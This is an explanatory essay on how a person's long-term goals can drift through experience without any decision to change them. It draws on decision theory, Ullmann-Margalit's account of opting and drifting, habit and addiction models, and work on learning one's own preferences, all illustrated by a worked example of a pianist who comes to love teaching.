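# How an agent's long-term goals can change through experience without a decision to change them

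## What it means for a goal to change without a decision

A long-term goal is an outcome or way of living that a person wants for its own sake and that guides their conduct over years, such as raising a family or living as a monk. These goals change over a life, often without the person deciding to change them. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed several processes that could cause this, including habit, adjustment to circumstances and the build-up of small choices. They disagree about how many apparent cases are really changes of goal, since a person who acts differently may only have learned something new about how to get what they always wanted.

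A pianist at twenty-five wants above all to perform. Practice earns nothing, so she teaches twenty hours a week to pay for her practice time. Ten years later she still teaches twenty hours a week, but teaching is now what she wants above all, though she never decided to want it. A long-run plan is the course of action a person follows over years to pursue their long-term goals, and at twenty-five the lessons were part of hers. A plan can change without the goal changing. She could have dropped the lessons for a job in a music shop and still thought of herself as a performer. Her actual case is odder because her goal changed while she kept the same timetable.

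### Preferences and what they rest on

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, describes what people want in terms of preferences, which rank one option above another. Many economists have treated preferences as a summary of behaviour. On this view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that they never take coffee when they could have tea. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), a philosophical introduction to the subject, take a preference to be a state of mind that guides choice and can therefore explain it.

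A record of the pianist's working week would contain the same twenty hours at thirty-five as at twenty-five. A defender of the behavioural reading can reply that her choices would differ if her circumstances did. If an aunt had left her enough money to live on, she would have stopped teaching at twenty-five but would carry on at thirty-five. This reply is fair, but it relies on choices she never had to make, and it leaves open what about her would make them differ.

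A utility function gives higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and being rejected has −10, and not applying has 0. If the chance of acceptance is 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying (the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than the utility of not applying, so the student should apply.

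Two different changes could lead the student not to apply. Suppose the student learns that the chance of getting in is only 30 per cent. The sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so the student should not apply, even though they value each outcome exactly as before. Or suppose the chance stays at 40 per cent but the student has come to care less about university, so that getting in is worth only 10. The sum is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. In both cases the student does not apply, so the two changes look the same from outside.

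The student who heard about the worse odds lost a derived preference, which a person holds because of a more basic preference and a belief. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a person who does not care which of two lottery tickets to take will want the left-hand one on learning that it has won, because all they ever wanted was a winning ticket. A fundamental preference does not rest on another preference and a belief. Their example is a woman who prefers the smell of old books to that of Chanel No. 5. Happy hours with a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* may have caused her preference, but she does not like the smell for the sake of anything else.

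What causes a preference may not be what supports it, so news can change what people want either by giving them a reason or without giving them one. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses their taste for company after learning from a letter that someone they loved has died. The letter contained information, but it gave the person no reason to think that parties were a poor route to something else they wanted. It simply changed what they wanted, which Strohmaier and Messerli count as a change in a fundamental preference.

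Which preference is basic can also vary from person to person. One believer may want to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another wants to do good because he wants to obey God. Some preferences seem to be both basic and instrumental. A citizen may want democracy for its own sake and also because it reduces corruption, and would still want it if it turned out not to reduce corruption. The pianist at thirty may well have been in this position, needing the fees but by then also fond of the work. If so, there may be no date on which teaching stopped being a means and became an end.

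### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the best-known account of how a life can change course with or without a decision. Her mid-1980s essay *Opting* argues that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but runs into trouble with very big ones, because a big decision alters the beliefs and desires by which the person decides, which she calls their "rationality base". *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021), an article on Oxford University Press's blog, explains the idea through food shopping. Fairly stable tastes and known prices are enough to settle a weekly grocery list. But suppose you want to spend a great deal of time with a friend from another culture, and doing so would probably leave you with the friend's tastes and habits. Your present tastes are then a doubtful guide, because the choice could change them.

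Ullmann-Margalit's term for facing such a decision squarely is *opting*, and she gives it four marks:

- The decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires.
- There is no way back, or none at a bearable cost.
- The person knows all this, and also believes that there is a genuine choice to make between live alternatives.
- The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may later judge their life by it.

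Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who must choose between a career as a concert pianist and one in mathematics or physics.

In *converting*, too, the person knows that their life is about to change, but they see no alternative, and their old life now looks wrong or even wicked. Ullmann-Margalit says that we expect reasons to guide someone who opts, whereas causes and motives usually move a convert. The outward act alone doesn't show whether someone opted or converted. St Paul is a clear convert, and she suspects that Tolstoy was one when he went to live as a peasant. Heine and Mahler changed their religion to remove an obstacle to their careers, which sounds much more like a decision.

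In one respect, *drifting* is the reverse of converting. The drifter knows she is making decisions but does not see that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps settled the shape of her life. Suppose the pianist took on one more pupil in the spring, then a Saturday class, then the lease on a room with space for two pianos. She made each decision sensibly, considering money and hours. Becoming a teacher was never among the options, so she could neither choose it nor turn it down. Drifting has no moment of choice in the sense that none of the drifter's many decisions is about whether to take up the new life.

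The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an entry on experiences that change both what people know and what they care about, describes love similarly. Two people share a smile, then coffee, then dinner. None of these events transforms them, but decades later they approach life quite differently.

But people can take small steps without drifting. Ullmann-Margalit mentions people who deliberately reduce a big decision to smaller steps, for instance by living together before they marry, or by teaching abroad for a term before they accept a post there. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* lists "testing the waters" among the useful strategies for choices that are hard to reverse. People who do this know throughout that they face a big decision. Others could recognize the big decision but would rather not. When an informed onlooker would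 say that the moment calls for opting, Ullmann-Margalit thinks we may sometimes suspect the drifter of self-deception.

She relies on evidence from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote in 1977 that a gradual increase in commitment can lock people into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. They also cited a study in which many lawbreakers had arrived at a life of crime in this way. These reports are observational, and they describe what people end up committed to, which can differ from what they end up wanting. For example, a man can drift into a legal career and hate it for thirty years while keeping the goals he had as a student.

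A goal that changes without a decision may still change for reasons. Ullmann-Margalit argued in her later work that people cannot justify their most basic commitments by reasons, because all their reasons come from inside the framework those commitments form. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) objects that this wrongly treats a person's beliefs and norms as a deductive system with fixed axioms. People notice that a norm has results they dislike and revise it, much as scientists revise a theory. If Ben-Menahem is right, which seems likely, the pianist could have had good reasons for caring more about teaching each year, such as seeing what it did for her pupils, without ever deciding to.

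### Two meanings of "unwitting"

People describe changes like the pianist's as unwitting, which can mean that she did not decide on the change or that she did not notice it. These often go together, but either can occur without the other.

A person can notice a goal changing without having decided to change it. Converts notice the change acutely and deny that they chose it. A less dramatic example would be a pianist who realises, in her fourth year of teaching and while the change is still going on, that she is now sorry when a pupil cancels, though she used to be glad of the free hour.

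Some people do set out to change their own wants, which the political theorist Jon Elster calls character planning. Imagine a man who decides to become fond of opera because his wife loves it. He buys a season ticket and grows to love opera. Fifteen years later, he has forgotten that decision and tells his friends that he has always loved it.

Some experimental evidence supports that kind of forgetting. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, gave people a text that either agreed or conflicted with their beliefs, then asked them for their current and earlier beliefs. Those who read a conflicting text were more likely to change their minds, and people's memories of their earlier beliefs leaned towards their current ones. The experiment was about beliefs, not goals, so it is only suggestive here. Still, if people can misremember a belief they stated before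 reading a text, they could plausibly misremember what they wanted ten years ago.

### When a change counts as drift

Drift is a change that meets three conditions: it lasts, it alters a long-term goal, and the agent made no decision aimed at producing it. This differs from what Ullmann-Margalit calls "drifting."

1. An end has changed, and not only a means. If the pianist teaches more because her rent has gone up, her plan has changed and her goal has not.
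2. The change lasts. A month of disgust with the piano after a bad recital does not count.
3. The agent made no choice with the aim of producing the change. The pianist chose her pupils, but she chose them for the fees.

Whether she noticed is not on the list.

The third condition can include changes that the agent predicted. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay, describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He made this big decision knowingly, so he seems to meet her criteria for opting. But he had the child despite the preferences he expected to acquire, not in order to acquire them. If those preferences included new long-term goals, the goals came about by drift, even though he had predicted them.

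The third condition requires only that the person did something in order to come to care about a thing, as the man with the season ticket did and the pianist did not. This is much less than self-creation, so the condition can be applied without solving the puzzle of how anyone could acquire a new value on purpose. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes that puzzle. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, the person is only working out the implications of who they already were. If the new values conflict with the old ones, it is hard to see how the change could be the person's own work.

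Even if the pianist seems to meet all three conditions, what happened to her has at least six possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

- Ten years of lessons gave her a taste for teaching, simply through repetition.
- Her goal never changed, and she learned that teaching gives her more of what she had always wanted from music.
- Contentment with her present life has altered the value she gives to her years of practice and to the concerts she might still play.
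- Her wants adjusted to the choices she had already made, or to the options she had left once a concert career was out of reach.
- Teaching started as a means to practice time and became an end.
- Each new pupil was a reasonable addition, and together they made up a life that she had never considered as a whole.

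## How past experience feeds into present tastes

Economists can describe how ten years of lessons might give the pianist a taste for teaching by letting the numbers in her utility function depend on what she has already done. Robert Pollak published an early model of this kind in 1970, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker another in 1971. In these models, a person chooses what is best by their present tastes, and that choice changes the tastes they bring to the next one.

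We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of demand, meaning how much of each thing a person chooses at given prices and income. Short-run demand is what they choose with their current tastes. Long-run demand is what they settle on if prices and income stay the same until their tastes stop changing. In *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, a review and extension of this work, Day remarks that economists could safely leave changes in taste to psychologists if people settled down quickly and then chose like someone with fixed tastes.

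### Habits that fade

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the pianist has ten hours a week to divide between teaching (x) and practice (y). Her utility for the week is

a × log(x − b) + (1 − a) × log(y − d).

The weight a, here 0.2, measures how much teaching matters to her relative to practice. The logarithm makes each extra hour worth less than the one before. Her habit is represented by b, which is half of last week's teaching hours, and d, which is half of last week's practice hours. She has come to take those amounts for granted, so only hours beyond them add to her utility.

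To get the most out of the week, she first covers b and d, then splits the remaining hours according to the weights. Last week's hours came to ten, so b and d together take up five. She spends a fifth of the remaining five hours, or one hour, on teaching. Each week she therefore teaches half as many hours as she did the week before, plus one. If she taught two hours last week, she will teach two hours this week and every week after.

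Now a school makes her teach six hours for one week and then lets her choose for herself again. Each week she chooses one hour plus half of the previous week's hours, so she teaches 4 hours, then 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, moving back towards two. The forced week changed what she wanted, since a pianist who had never done it would have chosen two hours all along. But the change halves every week and has practically gone after a couple of months.

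A stronger habit only slows this down. If b and d were nine-tenths of last week's hours, she would still be teaching about 3.4 hours ten weeks after the school released her, but her hours would still be falling towards two. Habit keeps her choices close to the recent past, but they still move towards the same place because the weight of 0.2 has not changed. So habit alone need not produce drift, which by definition has to last.

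The same arithmetic shows why long-run demand usually responds more strongly to prices than short-run demand. Suppose the pianist's pupils move away, so each hour of teaching now also takes an hour of travel. Someone without habits would immediately cut teaching from two hours to one. She cuts it to 1.4 hours in the first week, then to 1.2 and 1.1, because at first she is still used to the old amount. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, works through a similar case in which the proportion of two goods a person buys depends on their relative price and on an average of past proportions. With his illustrative values, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one good lowers its proportion by 0.5 per cent at first and by 1 per cent in the end.

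Once the pianist has settled, she behaves exactly like someone with no habits and the utility function 0.2 × log(x) + 0.8 × log(y). Economists call this a long-run utility function. If a person has one, their tastes can shift from week to week, but a single fixed ranking explains all the choices they eventually settle on. In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, Pollak (1976) assumed that habits are linear, as the pianist's are, and that spending on each good rises linearly with income. He found that a long-run utility function then exists only if the settled choices could have come from short-run utility that is additive, with a separate term for each good. The pianist's utility has that form. But Pollak also gave a counterexample to a conjecture by von Weizsäcker about when long-run utility functions exist, so their existence can't be assumed.

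Day cites several studies that found past consumption influencing present consumption, including one from 1980 with very strong evidence from individual households. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no evidence of habit formation from one year to the next in the food spending of American households. The result held under several changes to the specification, and for broader measures of spending on services and non-durable goods. It is compatible with habits like the pianist's, since a habit that halves every week leaves nothing to measure after a year. It counts more against the idea that ordinary consumption habits last for years, as a theory of lasting change would need them to. Buying food is also quite different from pursuing a career or practicing a religion, and none of this evidence is directly about long-term goals.

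### More than one place to settle

In a version without the habit term, the pianist's utility is a × log(x) + (1 − a) × log(y), and experience changes the weight instead. Her weight on teaching is 0.2 if she taught less than five hours last week and 0.7 if she taught five or more. Perhaps she hears only scales when she teaches less than that, but knows her pupils well enough to enjoy their progress when she teaches more.

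With these preferences, she divides her ten hours in proportion to the weights. At a weight of 0.2 on teaching, she teaches two hours, which is less than five, so her weight stays at 0.2 and she keeps teaching two hours. Then the school makes her teach six hours for a week. Because six is more than five, her weight rises to 0.7, and when the requirement ends she chooses seven hours. Seven is also more than five, so she chooses seven again the next week.

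| | Forced week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours taught, habit model | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Hours taught, threshold model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The school imposed the same constraint for the same length of time in both models. In the threshold model, it leaves her at seven hours permanently unless something else, such as a bad flu, pushes her below five. If the school had asked for four hours instead of six, she would have gone straight back to two.

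The difference arises because the threshold model has two stable points, two hours and seven, and a temporary push can move her from one to the other. Where she ends up depends on her history as well as her circumstances, which economists call path dependence. Von Weizsäcker describes the same pattern for a consumer with a fixed budget, with a "watershed" between two stable points. The side on which the consumer starts determines which point they reach.

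An agent at one stable point also tends to prefer it to the others. When the pianist puts a weight of 0.2 on teaching, two hours of teaching and eight of practice give her a utility of 1.80 (using natural logarithms), while seven hours of teaching and three of practice would give her 1.27. When the weight is 0.7, seven and three give her 1.69, while two and eight would give her 1.11. So if asked, she would honestly say that she preferred her current life, both before and after the school's intervention. Von Weizsäcker thinks the same can be true of whole countries. The British, the Germans and the Swiss finance health care in three different ways, and in his view each of them strongly prefers their own. He suspects that two of the three could do better, but that they would never discover this through small experiments, because a small step away from a stable point feels like a loss.

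*Reflections on the Cultivation of Taste* proposes that multiple stable points explain why people divide into fans and non-fans of something, and why some nations drink coffee and others tea. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't establish it, because people who differed from the start would also divide into fans and non-fans.

When consuming a good strengthens the taste for it, a person's tastes may change without any outside push. In one of Day's examples, the weight on a good is proportional to how much of it the person consumed last time. Suppose, likewise, that the pianist's weight on teaching is 0.11 times last week's teaching hours, up to a maximum of 1. With ten hours to divide, she teaches 1.1 times as much each week as the week before, until she does nothing else. With only nine hours, she teaches 0.99 times as much each week, and her teaching slowly dwindles to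 nothing. Two pianists with identical psychology therefore end up at opposite extremes because one has an extra free hour. Day points out that a person on such a path believes each step is an improvement, which is true by their current tastes.

A series of such improvements could lead people in a circle if they always came to prefer whatever they didn't have. They would gladly swap teaching for performing, then gladly swap back. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that human tastes mostly work the other way. Living with something makes people rank it higher against the alternatives, so they resist a change and, once it has happened, resist changing back. His later paper proves that, given some technical conditions, a person with such tastes can't return to the starting point by a series of improvements. If he is right about human tastes, improvements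 can still take people a long way from where they began.

Day doubts that people are so conservative, because seeking variety seems to him such a large part of life. In another of his models, a person's taste for something grows with experience up to a point and then reverses. Depending on income and the strength of the reversal, their consumption may settle down, cycle between fixed levels or jump about without ever repeating. If the pianist's tastes worked like this, she might alternate between about five hours of teaching one week and eight the next. Her preferences would keep changing, but this wouldn't be drift either, because no change would last and a fixed rule of boredom and recovery would produce them all.

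### Seeing the change coming

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) describes a person who looks ahead, whereas the pianist has so far considered only the current week. The person's past consumption builds up a stock, which decays over time and affects how much they enjoy consuming more. Knowing this, they plan their consumption over their whole life. Becker and Murphy apply the idea to work, music and religion as well as to cigarettes and heroin.

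If the pianist in the threshold model has this kind of foresight, her choice changes. After the forced week her weight on teaching is 0.7, and she would like to teach seven hours, but she knows that one week at 4.9 hours would bring the weight back down to 0.2. Her utility would be 1.60 in that week and 1.80 in every week after it, compared with 1.69 a week if she kept teaching seven hours. Unless she cares very little about the future, she puts up with the worse week and goes back to being a performer. The pianist without foresight keeps teaching seven hours because she only considers the current week, in which seven hours is better than 4.9.

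The figures 1.80 and 1.69 belong to different sets of tastes. Becker and Murphy can compare them because they give the person one lifelong utility function that takes in past consumption, but von Weizsäcker holds that utilities under different tastes aren't comparable. Comparability matters once the pianist has foresight. If we add 0.2 to all her utilities whenever her weight is 0.7, the pianist without foresight behaves exactly as before, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best. But the pianist with foresight now expects 1.89 a week from the teaching life, compared with 1.80 from the performing life. She would volunteer for a five-hour week to acquire the taste, which would be character planning, and no one could work out from the other pianist's behaviour which set of numbers was right.

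Foresight doesn't always prevent drift, though it does in these examples, where a pianist who foresees the effect of experience either goes back or changes on purpose. Becker and Murphy show that a temporary event can permanently "hook" a fully rational person. Extreme stress raises the person's demand for a drug, and by the time the stress ends, they have built up such a large stock of past consumption that carrying on is their best plan. Becker and Murphy mention American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam. Most stopped when they came home, but many did not, and others moved on to alcohol. A soldier who foresaw this and took the drug for relief still wouldn't have taken it in order to become someone who wanted it. If a long-term goal changed this way, the change would count as drift, as it does for Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father.

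Becker and Murphy would not call this a change of taste, because for them, as for Stigler and Becker in 1977, the underlying utility function stays fixed. They do offer a way to tell agents who foresee how present choices will affect their later wants from agents who don't. Suppose the pianist learns in spring that the rent on her teaching room will double in autumn. If she has foresight, she starts cutting back in spring, because lessons now would leave her wanting lessons when they are expensive. Without foresight, she carries on until the rent goes up, which is the pattern implied by the earlier models of Pollak and von Weizsäcker.

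Becker and Murphy point to smoking as evidence that people look ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States was 34 per cent lower eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report than it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975. This is good evidence that many people care about their health decades ahead, but much weaker evidence that they foresee their own tastes, since a teenager can refuse a cigarette for fear of cancer without considering how much they would want the next one.

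People may not foresee their tastes very well. Von Weizsäcker bases his theory on the observation that people mostly expect to keep their present preferences, a tendency close to what psychologists and economists call projection bias. Day adds that when tastes respond to experience in complicated ways, it can be extremely difficult to work out the effects even a few periods ahead. He expects people to plan for changes in their own tastes only in a few important choices, where the effect is strong and they can learn roughly how it works.

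### When a shifting taste helps

All this makes it sound as though an agent whose tastes shift unforeseen is simply worse off than one who sees further. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argued in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that an agent with a mistaken picture of the world can do better if surprises change what it wants. They imagined a factory manager who has a fixed number of labour hours and has to decide how many to spend on production and how many on maintenance. The manager wants as much output as possible. If x is the number of production hours, the manager believes that

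output = kx − x²,

where k stands for how productive the work is. More production raises output at first, but too much of it starves the factory of maintenance. The manager doesn't know k, and estimates it each period from the latest output. By this equation the best choice of x is half of k.

The manager doesn't know that someone is stealing from the factory. True output is kx − x² − L, where L is the amount stolen. The amount stolen is the same whatever the manager does, so it doesn't affect the best choice of x. But the manager mistakes the missing output for low productivity and so spends too little time on production.

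For example, suppose k is 100, L is 800, and the manager starts with 20 production hours. Output is 800, so the manager estimates that k is 60 and chooses 30 hours next. The choices then rise towards 40 hours and settle there. At 40 hours, the manager estimates that k is 80 and correctly predicts an output of 1,600. The best choice was 50 hours, with an output of 1,700, but because the manager's mistake now produces correct predictions, nothing that happens in the factory will reveal it.

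Cohen and Axelrod then let the manager develop a liking for production work itself. The manager's utility becomes output plus w times x, where w starts at zero and changes after each period by this rule:

new w = old w + (change in x ÷ x) × (surprise ÷ x).

The surprise is the difference between the utility the manager got and the utility the manager expected. The value of w goes up if the manager increases production hours and gets more utility than expected, or cuts hours and gets less than expected. Cohen and Axelrod chose this rule so that surprises would affect the manager's preferences without sending them out of control.

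In the second period of the example, the manager moves from 20 hours to 30, expects an output of 900 and gets 1,300. This surprise of 400 raises w by (10 ÷ 30) × (400 ÷ 30), or about 4.4. The manager's best choice is now half the sum of k and w, or 38.9 hours instead of 36.7. Further surprises are smaller, and the manager settles at about 43.9 hours, with a w of about 6 and an output of about 1,663. The manager with fixed tastes got 1,600, so the new liking for production has closed more than 60 per cent of the gap between that output and the best possible result.

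This works because the manager's mistake has a consistent direction. When the manager adds hours, the same theft is spread over more of them, so the results beat expectations. When the manager cuts hours, the results disappoint. In both cases the rule raises w, which pushes the manager towards the hours that the mistaken belief had discouraged. It matters that the comparison is in output, because a manager who has come to enjoy production would score higher on utility just for enjoying it.

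Cohen and Axelrod found that the manager with changing tastes does better for a wide range of starting values, but not all. The result depends on how large the loss is compared with the initial number of hours. If the manager in the example had started with an unrealistic 200 hours and then cut back to 48, the unpleasant surprise would have pushed w up to about 40. The manager would have ended at about 64 hours with an output of roughly 1,500, which is worse than with fixed tastes.

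Cohen and Axelrod also remark that the change in utility need not be conscious. It can help even if the manager never suspects that the equation is wrong or decides to value production more. On the definition of drift used here, a manager who lastingly came to want production for its own sake would have drifted, and the factory would be better off for it. The factory is a simplified model, and they chose the rule for illustration. It shows that a shift in tastes can make up for a mistaken belief, but not how often human tastes shift in such a helpful direction.

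The new taste can also outlast the problem it solved. Suppose the theft stops. The manager's next estimate of k is 100, which is correct, but w is still 6. The manager therefore chooses 53 hours and gets an output of 2,491, when 50 hours would have given 2,500. The rule does not lower w, because the manager's predictions are now accurate and there are no more surprises. A manager who had caught the thief at the beginning would have chosen 50 hours all along without needing to like production.

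## Whether the goal changed or the agent learned something

A pianist who ends up wanting to teach may have wanted the same thing all along. Stigler and Becker (1977) take this idea furthest in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they propose that tastes stay the same over time and hardly differ between people. If they are right about everyone, long-term goals never drift. On their view, an economist who sees behaviour change should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined.

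### Fixed tastes and growing skill

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people ultimately want only certain basic things, called commodities, which they make for themselves from market goods, time and skill. A music lover, for example, uses hours of listening to produce "music appreciation". Past listening builds skill, which Stigler and Becker treat as a kind of "consumption capital", so each hour of listening produces more appreciation. Because appreciation now takes less time to produce, its "shadow price" has fallen. The music lover listens more over the years because of this lower price, while caring about music exactly as much as before.

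We can describe the pianist in the same way. Suppose her utility for the week is always

√(satisfaction from teaching) + √(satisfaction from practice).

An hour of practice gives her 12 units of satisfaction. An hour of teaching gives her only 3 while she is new to it, but 28 once she knows her pupils and what to do with them. She does best by dividing her ten hours in proportion to these yields, so at first she teaches for two hours and practises for eight, and later she teaches for seven and practises for three. A unit of satisfaction from teaching used to take her 20 minutes, and now it takes about two.

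These are the same hours she chose in the earlier threshold model, where her tastes changed. If she teaches for x hours, the teaching part of her utility is √(28x), or √28 × √x. We can read the 28 as her skill at getting satisfaction from lessons, or √28 as the importance she now gives to teaching. Both readings give the same equation, so they predict the same choices however many hours she has. An examiner could measure how well she teaches, but that is different from how much satisfaction she gets from it.

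Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it as the more productive assumption, because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to taste tends to stop looking for an explanation. One surprising result of their approach is that more skill need not mean more hours. A pianist who wanted only a certain amount of satisfaction from teaching could get it in less time as their skill grew. Heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so users who are unwilling to give up much euphoria take more heroin while enjoying it less.

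One explanation for why older people change less than young people when the world changes is that older people have built up skills that suit their old way of life and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones. A sixty-year-old could therefore look set in their ways and a twenty-year-old look impressionable even if they had identical tastes.

Strohmaier and Messerli have two main objections. First, heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug left all the fundamental ones unchanged. The same applies to ordinary events such as growing up or pregnancy. Second, they question whether fixed tastes are the simpler assumption, because Stigler and Becker have to introduce a hidden object of desire in each case: euphoria for heroin, and social distinction for changing fashions.

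The second objection seems especially serious for long-term goals. At twenty-five the pianist wanted to perform, and she might well have turned down another life that offered just as much musical satisfaction. Stigler and Becker would have to say that she was wrong about what she wanted for its own sake. She may have been, but their equation's fit with her timetable is no evidence that she was. Still, many economists have been content not to pursue the question further. Hargreaves Heap (2024), in *What to Do about Preference Change*, complains that economics has largely ignored the subject.

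### Finding out what one wants

People can also have fixed tastes without knowing what they are. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes a shopper who has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana, and who must choose between the two. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't be sure how much she would like it.

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot modeled this situation using what they called adaptive utility. In their model, a person assigns a probability to each utility function that might turn out to be theirs. The person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities, and then revises the probabilities based on experience.

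Suppose the pianist knows that a year of performing is worth 6 to her. A year of teaching is worth 10 if she is a born teacher and 2 if she isn't. At twenty-five she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she is a born teacher, so she expects a year of teaching to be worth 4 (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2) and would rather perform. She takes pupils anyway, because she needs the fees. Born teachers enjoy 80 per cent of their terms, and other people enjoy 40 per cent. After one enjoyable term, the chance that she is a born teacher rises to 40 per cent, and the expected value of a year of teaching rises to 5.2. After two, the chance is 57 per cent and the expected value is about 6.6, so she would rather teach.

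This pianist has corrected a mistake, because teaching would have suited her just as well at twenty-five and she didn't know it. Stigler and Becker's pianist wasn't mistaken, since teaching gave her little satisfaction until she had the skill.

Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, treat trying things out as an investment in information. Suppose the pianist would learn from a single year of teaching how much she likes it. She expects 4 from that year instead of 6, an average loss of 2. In return, she has a one-in-four chance of gaining 4 in every later year, which is worth 1 a year on average. If she has more than two years left after the trial, she should try teaching even though she expects not to like it.

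This kind of learning can explain only some changes in preference. Before her first term, the pianist thinks she is equally likely to enjoy it or not. If she enjoys it, her estimate of a year's teaching will rise from 4 to 5.2, and if she doesn't, it will fall to 2.8. The average of these is still 4, so she can't expect her estimate to rise. But suppose that nearly everyone comes to prefer whatever life they settle into, as von Weizsäcker believes, and that people know this. Someone who was only learning about their own tastes would then prefer the new life before starting it. If people predictably come to prefer it only after they start, something besides learning is probably changing their preferences.

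Houlding likes the model but thinks Cyert and DeGroot apply it too widely. They use it to explain fads as consumers revising their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks fads are more likely to come from real changes in what people like.

### Learning what is worth wanting

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks experience can teach people what is worth wanting, not only what they already want. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), Millgram describes Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. She tried to save a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, because replacing it would have been expensive. Bringing it back to life thrilled her. She came to want to look after trees and then, more generally, the challenge of restoring living things to health.

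Millgram compares this to induction, reasoning from particular cases to a general conclusion, and later developed the idea in his book *Practical Induction*. Michelle's pleasure was evidence that tending trees was worth doing. If the work had become a chore, as waiting tables did for someone in another of Millgram's examples, that would have been evidence against it.

Millgram rejects the natural reply that Michelle always wanted pleasure and just found a new way to get it. He compares pleasure to the feeling of conviction people have when they open the refrigerator and see milk. People who investigate a question usually end up more convinced of something, but they are after the truth, and conviction is only a sign that they have found it. Someone who wanted conviction for its own sake might seek out people they find persuasive, but knowing why they were doing this would make them harder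 to convince. Similarly, if Michelle had only been interested in pleasure, she wouldn't have cared about the trees themselves.

If Millgram is right, Michelle's goal changed and she also learned something, because she acquired a new fundamental preference for a reason. If a pianist gradually came to care about teaching in the same way, their goals would have drifted, but they might also have been right to start caring about it.

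The weak point is that pleasure may be unreliable. Millgram accepts that it can mislead, as it does for drug addicts. Repetition may also make an activity pleasant, so ten years of lessons could leave the pianist enjoying them whether or not they deserved her devotion. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that pleasure carries information about adaptive value, roughly what helps an organism survive and reproduce. If so, pleasure could be a poor guide to careers even if it is a good guide to food.

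Millgram points out in an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, that natural selection couldn't have given people in advance the goals that each modern specialised job needs, and concludes that they have to learn what matters as they go. That seems true, but it also gives some reason to doubt that evolution tuned people's pleasures to those jobs.

### Models in which wants really change

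*A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) begins with people whose preferences change even though they don't seem to have learned anything relevant. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A poor person grows rich and stops caring about poverty. The second change is particularly hard to explain as learning, because the person still knows everything they used to know about poverty.

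In their model, every option has several dimensions, but only some are salient, meaning they affect what the person wants. The utility of an option is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions. Suppose performing scores 8 for artistic challenge and 2 for benefit to others, while teaching scores 3 and 9. If only artistic challenge is salient to the pianist, she prefers performing by 8 to 3. If benefit to others becomes salient too, she prefers teaching by 12 to 10, even if she knew all along how much good teaching does.

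They prove that preferences have this additive form whenever at least three dimensions can matter to the person and two conditions hold. First, the person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. Second, roughly, a newly salient dimension can change their preference between two options only if the options differ on it.

In the model, a change in salience, whatever its cause, leads to a change in preferences, while the values on each dimension stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli object to this because they think preferences that follow from a fixed weighing of reasons aren't fundamental, so the model still doesn't describe a fundamental change. Fixed values also rule out some changes that look possible. If the pianist at twenty-five had thought that responsibility for children made a life worse, a shift in salience could stop her minding it but could never make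 her treasure it.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models by how much they allow to vary. Suppose a year of teaching is worth 10 to the pianist if her pupils flourish and nothing if they don't. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will, so its expected value to her is 3.

- In classical conditioning, only her information changes. If she becomes certain that her pupils will flourish, the year is worth 10.
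- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her underlying beliefs can shift as well. A promising school concert might raise the chance to 60 per cent without settling the matter, so that the year is worth 6.
- In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can shift too. The chance might stay at 30 per cent while she comes to value her pupils' flourishing at 20, which again makes the year worth 6.

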